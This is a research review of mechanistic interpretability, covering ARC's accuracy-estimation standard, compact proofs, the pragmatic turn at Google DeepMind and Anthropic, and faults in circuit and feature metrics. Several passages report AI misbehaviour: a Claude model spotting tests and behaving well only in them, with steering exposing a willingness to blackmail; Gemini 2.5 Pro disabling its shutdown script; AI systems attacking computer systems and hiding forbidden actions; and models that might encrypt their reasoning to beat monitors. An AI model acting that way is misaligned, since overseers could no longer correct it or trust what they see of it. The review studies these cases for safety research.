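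Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared account for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons' activations. This reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons or worked out how the weights produce the pattern. The other, Keane, found that almost any ablation badly damaged the network's accuracy, so every neuron seems to matter. Keane described the network's memory as moving along a spiral, with the angle encoding the position of a number.

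Another participant asked Keane to use this account to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with formulas for the network's behaviour given which neurons are active at each step, but did not provide an estimate. Later in 2026, ARC still called the problem challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

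Judging by size alone may make the failure look worse for GPT-2 small than it is. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to analyse than ordinary MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step allows more intricate structure, but GPT-2 small has separate weights in each layer.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

An earlier project, which ARC funded, set a stricter requirement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Their head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the integer just below it, and copies what it attends to.

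The longest proof simply runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, or almost 17 million. A shorter one uses the fact that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the original too. These sequences keep the largest and the last number of the original and contain at most one other number, so it is enough to check combinations of three numbers. The shortest proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and check only combinations of two:

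| What the proof checks | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, ignoring that some terms barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of work, but the one that uses an extra fact about the model guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the simple account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this method, along with later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, as a way to score any explanation of a model's mechanism. It describes turning the explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum, then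 checking how high the minimum is and how much work the proof takes.

A proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value. This is like an adversarial ablation with an unlimited search, and it causes a similar difficulty. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices behind the attention scores, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. In GPT-2 small, such errors could compound over twelve layers.

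ARC concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks. It instead makes estimates by assuming that parts of a model are unrelated until someone finds a connection, just as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. For the same transformers, these estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were, but an unnoticed connection can make them wrong.

### Starting with random networks

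ARC now hopes to work up to trained networks by starting with random weights and adapting its methods to each step of training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed part of the first stage in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate the mean of each neuron's activity and how the neurons vary together, then carry this summary from layer to layer. More detailed versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

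In networks with 256 neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues' better methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They list narrow networks, trained networks and real-world data as open problems, and the last two apply to GPT-2 small.

ARC then opened a contest to improve on these results, and strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether. Some entries took other approaches. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, scored 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline by running every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs. Team Puffi calculated averages for the first nine of 32 layers, compared them with sampled averages, and used the difference to correct a sampled estimate for the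 last layer.

A fixed set of inputs contains no information about the network under study, so a method that uses one can beat random sampling without any understanding of that network. ARC's first test therefore measures understanding only if the estimate is also "mechanistic", a term ARC has not yet defined.

### Whether a person needs this much

The main strength of ARC's standard is that an explanation can't meet it just by sounding plausible. The explanation has to produce an estimate of the model's accuracy that is close to the true value. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC also adds enough noise to the model's weights to change its accuracy and checks whether the estimate changes with it. A description vague enough to fit every noisy copy equally well fails this test.

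But the standard also excludes knowledge that many people would call understanding. The account of neurons 2 and 4 is approximately right and helped ARC design a better network, yet it doesn't count as understanding until someone can use it to estimate the accuracy. A person who wants to know why GPT-2 small writes "Anna" may need to know about a few heads and the signals between them, but not a precise estimate of the model's average loss.

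An explanation could also pass the test without helping a person understand the model. ARC expects many explanations to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to read them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Passing would show that an explanation had left out nothing important to performance, but not that a person could learn from it how the model works.

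For GPT-2 small, it is unclear what the deduction should start from. The task in AlgZoo has an exact definition, so one can work out from the weights how often the network is right, but GPT-2's loss depends on what people write. The weights may show that the model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but they cannot prove that this is usually correct. An estimate would have to take such facts about text as given and deduce the rest, and nobody has yet shown how to separate those facts from what must be deduced in a trained language model.

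In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the organisation again, lists that separation among ARC's most ambitious goals. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to a riskier assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates a 10% or so chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

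## The view that complete understanding is the wrong goal

ARC would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can read. Other researchers doubt that people could ever read a complete explanation, and some think producing one would be a poor use of effort even if people could read it. Since late 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from full understanding as their main goal.

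### The argument from detail

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked Gao what full understanding would mean, and considered three possible answers:

1. One person can answer any question about the model without passing it to another system. The commenter objects that the world is very detailed, that a model takes in much of this detail, and that nobody can hold it all.
2. A person can answer any single question, given plenty of time to look up the relevant details. But a certain answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again takes all the detail.
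3. A person can give answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those from other methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. The commenter also sees little reason to call such a modest goal ambitious.

The objection about memory is correct even for GPT-2 small, which has a separate vector for each of 50,257 tokens. But people rarely ask for this kind of understanding of anything complicated. Engineers can find out why an operating system crashed by looking up the relevant parts of its source code, though none of them could recite all of it. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect any value in it. A debugger is useful even to programmers who don't have the whole program in mind. Without one, they have to print out a few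 values at a time, which takes many runs and can be misleading.

The objection about certainty is harder to answer, because a debugger shows only what happened on one run. But checking every part of a model doesn't require anyone to remember every part. Suppose we want to know which neurons in GPT-2 small can directly raise the logit of "Anna". Apart from the final normalisation, this depends on the dot product of each neuron's output vector with the embedding of "Anna". A laptop can calculate all 36,864 dot products in under a second, and we only need to understand the method to trust the result.

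Certainty about GPT-2 small is out of reach for now, mainly because its parts affect one another indirectly and in complicated ways. A neuron in one layer can change where a head attends three layers later, and a guarantee has to allow for the worst combination of such effects. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in transformers with a single attention head. A person with a perfect memory would face the same difficulty, but a better method of limiting the possible interactions could reduce it.

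Looking things up piece by piece also requires the pieces to fit together. Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether we might divide all relevant text into small regions, explain the model correctly in each, and still have no explanation that works everywhere. Something like this has already happened with head 9.1 of GPT-2 small. We know its roles in the circuits for years and for days, but they don't tell us what it does in a sentence with both. Nobody yet knows whether Braun and colleagues' decomposition is robust enough for us to merge such accounts.

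Self-repair is a reason to expect slow progress toward the more modest goal, but it isn't a permanent barrier. McDougall and colleagues explained part of it once they understood the negative heads. A pragmatic project can stop once it has answered its question, whereas even a modest attempt at full understanding goes on to study whatever is still unexplained. The commenter likes most of the ambitious research directions and thinks many of them are more likely to apply to very different future systems, but mainly objects to rallying people around a goal that is probably impossible.

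### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Complete understanding may not be worth the time even if it is achievable. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. They know that approach well, since Nanda worked on the 2021 framework and co-authors McDougall and Conmy helped explain head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

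Their new approach starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. Researchers choose a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for that problem and try the simplest methods first.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and was deliberately behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. In its simplest form, the method is

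v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(similar prompt that does not)

h becomes h − αv

where h is the activation at some layer and α sets the strength. With the sense of being tested partly suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of research on them. Nobody needed to know how the model recognises tests.

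But the same case also shows the problem with not understanding how a model works. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail people, while others did make it more willing. Without knowing how the model recognises tests, researchers can't easily tell which vector reveals its normal behaviour, or whether steering caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

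The team's experience with SAEs also contributed to the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing their reconstruction error, and found it hard to tell how useful a lower error was. Testing SAEs on practical tasks was more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier using a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary classifier, but the prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a person or place.

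Another investigation studied a model without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When told that shutdown came first, it always complied.

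Nanda and colleagues still see complete reverse engineering as one bet among several, and can't rule out that it will work with enough time. Many of the obstacles they list, such as superposition and self-repair, also apply to GPT-2 small. They also point out that models can write long chains of reasoning, choose each token partly at random, and use outside tools, which matters much more for recent models. An explanation of a recent model's behaviour may have to cover thousands of passes through the network and whatever the tools return.

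*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this way of judging research discourages work aimed at understanding. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but have to beat them on the same tasks. Projects therefore survive by scoring well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

The DeepMind team partly anticipated this objection by pointing out that a task can itself test understanding. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether a second group can find it. Any falsifiable prediction may also serve as a test. But the two sides disagree about whether a more faithful explanation counts as progress before it helps with anything else. Gao thinks it does, whereas Nanda and colleagues would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks.

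### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the 2021 framework originated. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at different levels of abstraction.

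Lindsey's two reasons concern how urgent the problem is, not whether full understanding is possible. First, a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

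The concern about written reasoning weakens part of DeepMind's case from a year earlier. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but the same method might fail on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants better ways to monitor activations directly. That makes interpretability more important, but a monitor can be useful without explaining the whole model.

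The improved J-lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe is one such tool. To translate activations into concepts more reliably than the original, they sort the activations into clusters, fit a separate translation for each, and combine the translations in a way that mostly discards the bad ones. The result shows an investigator which concepts were present at a given step, but not how the model computed them.

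*The Story So Far*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, overstates the case when it describes researchers as having abandoned the hope of one technique that would explain everything. Gao and Cammarata still defend the goal, and Cammarata describes the outlook for mechanistic interpretability as possibly far better than people thought. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest suggests that not all companies have turned away from the idea, though it is not evidence that Cammarata is right.

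### Whether lessons from GPT-1 would transfer

Even a complete explanation of GPT-1 might not help anyone understand the models that people now worry about. Nanda and colleagues consider GPT-2 small a poor place for open-ended exploration because they think it is so unlike the largest models that researchers could easily spend their time on quirks that occur nowhere else. They would support a project on it only if there were a particularly convincing reason.

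One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers, puts this doubt in numbers. GPT-2 small's loss is already most of the way from a crude baseline's to GPT-4's. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 10, GPT-2 small 3 and a far larger model 2. GPT-2 small then achieves seven eighths of the larger model's improvement over the baseline, mostly by learning things like grammar and common phrases. But the dangerous abilities would be in the remaining eighth, which GPT-2 small lacks. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of its performance predicts text no better than GPT-3.5 does.

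Another participant replies that GPT-4 is probably much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could learn something important about GPT-4 without explaining 98% of its performance. But they would have to study those places in GPT-4 itself, so this isn't a reason to start with GPT-1.

Some findings carry over from small models. Researchers discovered induction heads in two-layer models, then found heads that behave similarly on repeated text in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But an explanation from a small model may cover only part of what a head with the same name does in a larger one. Participants in the dialogue guessed that code for strict induction would recover only 10–20% of what such heads contribute. Real heads also match longer phrases, choose between several earlier continuations, and handle words that the tokenizer splits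 in different ways.

Methods may transfer to future models better than findings do. Nanda and colleagues say research on models unlike future ones is mostly useful for learning which methods work. They valued their discovery about known people and places more as evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things than for what it taught them about factual errors. A complete explanation of GPT-1 could be useful in the same way if the method that produced it also worked on larger models. Gao doesn't expect sparse training to scale to the largest models, but hopes it will lead to methods that do.

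Gao also thinks understanding lasts longer than a practical fix. A programmer who repairs software by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will break again, but one who knows the cause can tell which changes are dangerous. Both sides expect future AI to differ greatly from today's. The DeepMind team sees this as a reason to stay close to the newest models, while Gao sees it as a reason to look for principles that don't depend on any one model.

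The principles may still depend on the model's design. If Cammarata is right that later improvements made networks cleaner, some of the work on GPT-1 would go into problems that newer models don't have. testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's methods work on the unpublished designs of leading AI companies, but expects at least some of the work to carry over until fully recurrent networks become the norm. ARC's difficulties with tiny recurrent networks suggest that a shift to recurrent designs could be a serious setback.

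Another commenter on Gao's essay suggests completely explaining a one-layer model, then a two-layer one, then a four-layer one. If the methods and findings from each model made the next much quicker to explain, that would be good evidence that explaining GPT-1 would help with larger models, but if researchers had to start again each time, explaining it probably wouldn't help.

### Where the two sides still disagree

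Both sides agree that nobody is close to explaining a whole language model, that partial understanding has already been useful, and that some people should keep working on the ambitious goal. Their disagreement about feasibility is also partly about timing. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and care most about the next two to five in case advanced AI arrives early. One supporter of Gao's essay calls a research direction promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The shorter timescale can make the same slow progress look like a reason to stop rather than continue.

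They also disagree about how long practical tools will keep working. According to the same supporter, most pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and optimise against it, which creates pressure towards models that hide whatever the signal detects. Training directly against the signal is riskier than using it only to choose between methods, but both create some of this pressure. Someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and a deeper explanation might be harder to fool. Another commenter warns that a model could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late.

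A model that acts on encrypted thoughts has to decode them somewhere, so a complete explanation of the model would include the decoding mechanism. An explanation that covered 99% of the model's performance might miss it, because the mechanism could have almost no effect on ordinary text. Protection against deliberate hiding is one of the best reasons to want full understanding, but it depends on the part of the explanation that is hardest to finish.

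## Whether the metrics measure understanding

Supporters and critics of full understanding both rely on scores to judge how far the field has got. Researchers can test a score by applying it to a model whose workings they already know, or to one that has learned nothing, and checking whether the result makes sense.

### Models with a known answer

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced it so that researchers could try their methods on models they fully understand. An early comparison ran three automatic circuit searches on two compiled models, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the searches had been scored against the wrong list of connections. It listed those that matter under zero ablation, but the searches used resampling. When scored against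 a list made for resampling, all three searches recovered the circuit perfectly.

Compiled models are unusually easy targets because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 transformers that are more natural but still contain a known circuit. In 85 of them the circuit is a compiled program, and in the last it is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The training procedure assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer. It then runs the program on one input, but replaces the value of one step with the value that step takes on a second input. It does the same with the matching part of the transformer and penalises any difference between the two outputs. A transformer could pass this test while doing some of the work in parts that match no step, so a second penalty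 applies whenever swapping the output of such a part changes the answer.

Gupta and colleagues compared several searches on 16 of these models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output, found the true circuit more reliably than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC result would be better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and did not show which of the two methods was better.

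These models may give ACDC an advantage, however, because their gradients are unusually small. Zero-ablating parts outside the circuit also changes the output, so even here the "true" circuit is correct only for some ablations. And because each model performs a single small task, a search that works on them may still fail on GPT-2 small, though one that fails on them will probably fail there too.

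### One circuit, many scores

Researchers have no known correct explanation of GPT-2 small to check their work against, so they have to rely on faithfulness scores. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which its discoverers had scored at 87%. The score rose when they cut only the connections outside the circuit instead of replacing whole heads, and it fell when they replaced heads at every token position instead of only at positions where the circuit did not include them. Some combinations of methods gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

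The version closest to the circuit as originally described had a median score well over 100%, which means the logit difference between the right and wrong names was typically larger in the circuit than in the full model. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. A score can get that large when the model's logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero.

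The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, fixes most of these choices. Every test sentence comes with a set counterfactual, which supplies the replacement activations. If m is the logit difference between the answers to the two sentences, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A search method ranks all the connections, and the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from the top 0.1% of connections to all of them. The circuit–model distance is the area between f and 1 over this range, so 0 is best. A second score, the area under f, rewards circuits for doing the task well even if they do it better than the model.

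Mueller and colleagues also included a random ranking of connections as a control, and one of the InterpBench models as a known answer. For that model they report the chance that a connection inside the true circuit ranks above one outside it. Some of their results for the indirect-object task are these:

| Search method | Known circuit: correct ranking (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
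|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measuring each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Refined gradient estimate (integrated gradients) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The method with the best score on GPT-2 small did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and they note that it scores each connection separately. The two columns come from different models, so they do not prove that a wrong circuit can have a low distance. But only the known circuit allows a check against the truth, and the methods rank differently on that check.

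The distance also barely reflects the quality of circuits small enough to read. If a method's circuits were worthless below 2% of the connections and perfect above that, its distance would be only 0.02. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 connections between its heads, MLP layers, embedding and output, so 2% is about 650.

Results from other studies sometimes disagree with the benchmark. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used the simple gradient estimate on GPT-2 and kept 5% of the connections. The circuit found on sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to" had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 when the names were in the order "Paul and Anna". Values that low at 5% are incompatible with the benchmark's distance of 0.03, so the two studies must differ in their sentences or their scoring. Standard tasks help only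 if people use them in the same way. GPT-2 small also has only one usable task in the benchmark, because it scores 10% or less on the others.

### Controls with nothing to find

Automatic scores for feature descriptions also need a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For some copies, they drew the new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged from each description alone whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models.

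In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance, which helps explain the main result. A network with random weights still responds to the same token in a similar way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "trainers", and a language model can describe it correctly, although the network has learned nothing about trainers.

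The features from trained and random models do differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, where features tend to be more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs capture anything the model learned in training, though, as Heap and colleagues say, it does not show that they capture nothing.

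The problem may be milder for GPT-2 small, because the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller Pythia models. Scores based on the model's loss avoid the problem altogether, since a random network has no good predictions for an explanation to preserve.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the opposite control, keeping the trained model and randomising parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In a test of editing facts, it scored 0.73 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72.

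This version is only partly random, because training can still determine 36% of the squared length of a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction. Fixing the directions completely did more harm, lowering the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduced from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The usual tests can therefore partly distinguish a fully random dictionary from a trained one, but can barely distinguish a mostly random one.

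Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reproduced 71% of the variation. One of them recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Reconstruction error did not distinguish the four designs, and it also favours common features, which is a problem for explaining rare behaviour.

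Controls make a good score more informative. *Sparse Transformer* reports that descriptions of its neurons let a language model classify passages with 86.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. The equal-width comparison shows that the sparse model's higher score isn't due only to its having more neurons.

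### Many explanations of one behaviour

Several explanations may pass even a sound test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough for a computer to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

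They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "one without the other, or the other without the one". For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. A match counted as perfect only if it predicted the result of every swap of an intermediate value.

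As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. That is mildly encouraging for language models. Apart from the small amount of noise added in training, XOR has only four possible inputs, so most readings are never tested on a case that could refute them. GPT-2 small handles far more varied inputs.

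Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, nevertheless found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an indirect-object circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Twenty circuits from repeated searches had 11 connections in common.

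Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing circuit A from the model leaves 93% of circuit B's connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about chance. B can do the task on its own, but this doesn't show that it does so in the full model.

Their smallest circuit strengthens the doubt. It has three connections, from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It gets 86.7% of sentences right, even though head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of the right name in the full model. This probably happens because cutting off the head's queries and keys forces it to attend equally to every token, so it suppresses "Paul", which occurs twice, more than "Anna", which occurs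 once. If so, the circuit solves the task with a real part of GPT-2 small, but uses that part differently than the full model does.

Accuracy is a weak requirement here, since the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used another search method, with the goal of matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when the loss covered only the task. The stricter criterion removed much of the variety among the circuits, but far from all of it.

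Circuits with different connections may also be versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for continuing repeated sequences from five Pythia models. Some searches used only common tokens and others only rare ones. The circuits looked specialised, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. Except in the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

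The same study shows how a lenient test can hide such details. Many evaluations keep every connection that leaves a selected part, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

The choice of circuit unit also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five newer models, circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed between examples. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took small groups of neurons that seemed to answer a question and tested every subset of each group. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident.

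Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Physics also has two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. Those who want a single explanation could demand more, such as an account of every state of the network and a causal reason for leaving any part out.

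A fully understood model can have several acceptable descriptions if they agree about everything that could happen in it. Circuits A and B agree on the sentences used to find them, but they imply different results when someone removes a connection that only one of them contains. Researchers can run that experiment and reject at least one of the two as a complete account.

### Meanings that change and pathways that wake up

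A neuron can also seem to have a clear meaning because the examples used to interpret it are too similar. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Neuron 221 seemed to encode a different simple concept on each of three datasets, one of them a collection of books. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

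*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this is less likely when a neuron promotes one particular next token and when the text comes from many sources. However, its examples cover only each neuron's strongest activity. This matters because *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found that descriptions scored significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, although its learned features still beat the alternatives.

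Experiments that change activations can mislead in a different way, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains. Many studies look for a direction in a layer that carries some information, then copy the activation along that direction from one input to another. If the output changes as expected, that doesn't prove the direction carries the information, because the direction may combine a disconnected direction, which varies between inputs but affects nothing later, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

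Suppose the activation, written as (disconnected coordinate, dormant coordinate), is (0, 0) on input A and (4, 0) on input B. Copying the component along the diagonal from B into A gives (2, 2). The dormant coordinate is now 2, a value it has on neither input, and this changes the output. Copying the whole activation would give (4, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

On the indirect-object task, copying the activation along a direction of this kind in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Copying the whole layer's activation increased it slightly, by 8%.

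Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute matters because distributed alignment search, the method at issue, does well on benchmarks. In one of Mueller and colleagues' tests, it located the position of the right answer in Google's Gemma 2 with 76% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 63% for selected single dimensions of the activations and 54% for selected SAE features.

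*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds evidence for both sides. It found that even the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than copying the whole activation. It also found that a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway without making the activations unusually large, so checking their size does not detect this.

Comparing a direction with the whole activation is a useful way to detect a possible illusion, but it can give a false alarm when two parts of a layer have real effects that cancel out. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check whether the part that produces the effect varies on ordinary text.

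### A validation protocol

For a proposed explanation of GPT-2 small, these studies suggest the following checks:

1. State in advance which texts, units and ablation define the behaviour, and what result would refute the explanation.
2. Run the same method on models with known circuits, and use an answer key that matches the ablation.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. If it uses a learned dictionary, repeat it with a partly random one too. Report the scores side by side.
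4. Keep only the connections the explanation names. Give the score for several ablations, with the spread over single sentences as well as the average.
5. Search again from other random starts, with a penalty for reusing connections. Where two explanations disagree, find an intervention for which they predict different results and carry it out on the full model.
6. Test descriptions on kinds of text that nobody used to write them, including passages where the neuron or feature is only weakly active.
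7. Compare any learned direction with a swap of the whole activation. If their effects differ, check whether the component responsible ever varies without intervention.

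## What happens when a metric becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when people make a measure their target, it tends to stop measuring what they chose it for. Suppose an explanation's score is its true quality plus error, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If someone scores a million explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, typically half of its lead over the average score will come from quality and half from error. If a few bad explanations have enormous errors, a long search will find one of them, and nearly all of its lead will come from error.

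Interpretability researchers can make a metric the target in two ways. They can search for the highest-scoring explanation of a fixed model and end up with a wrong one. They can also train the model itself to score well, which may change it without making it easier to understand.

### Six pieces that predict "her"

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues described a misleading search in the four-layer model they had split into subcomponents. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her". A program gave every subcomponent a strength between 0 and 1 at each token, then lowered as many strengths as possible while keeping "her" likely.

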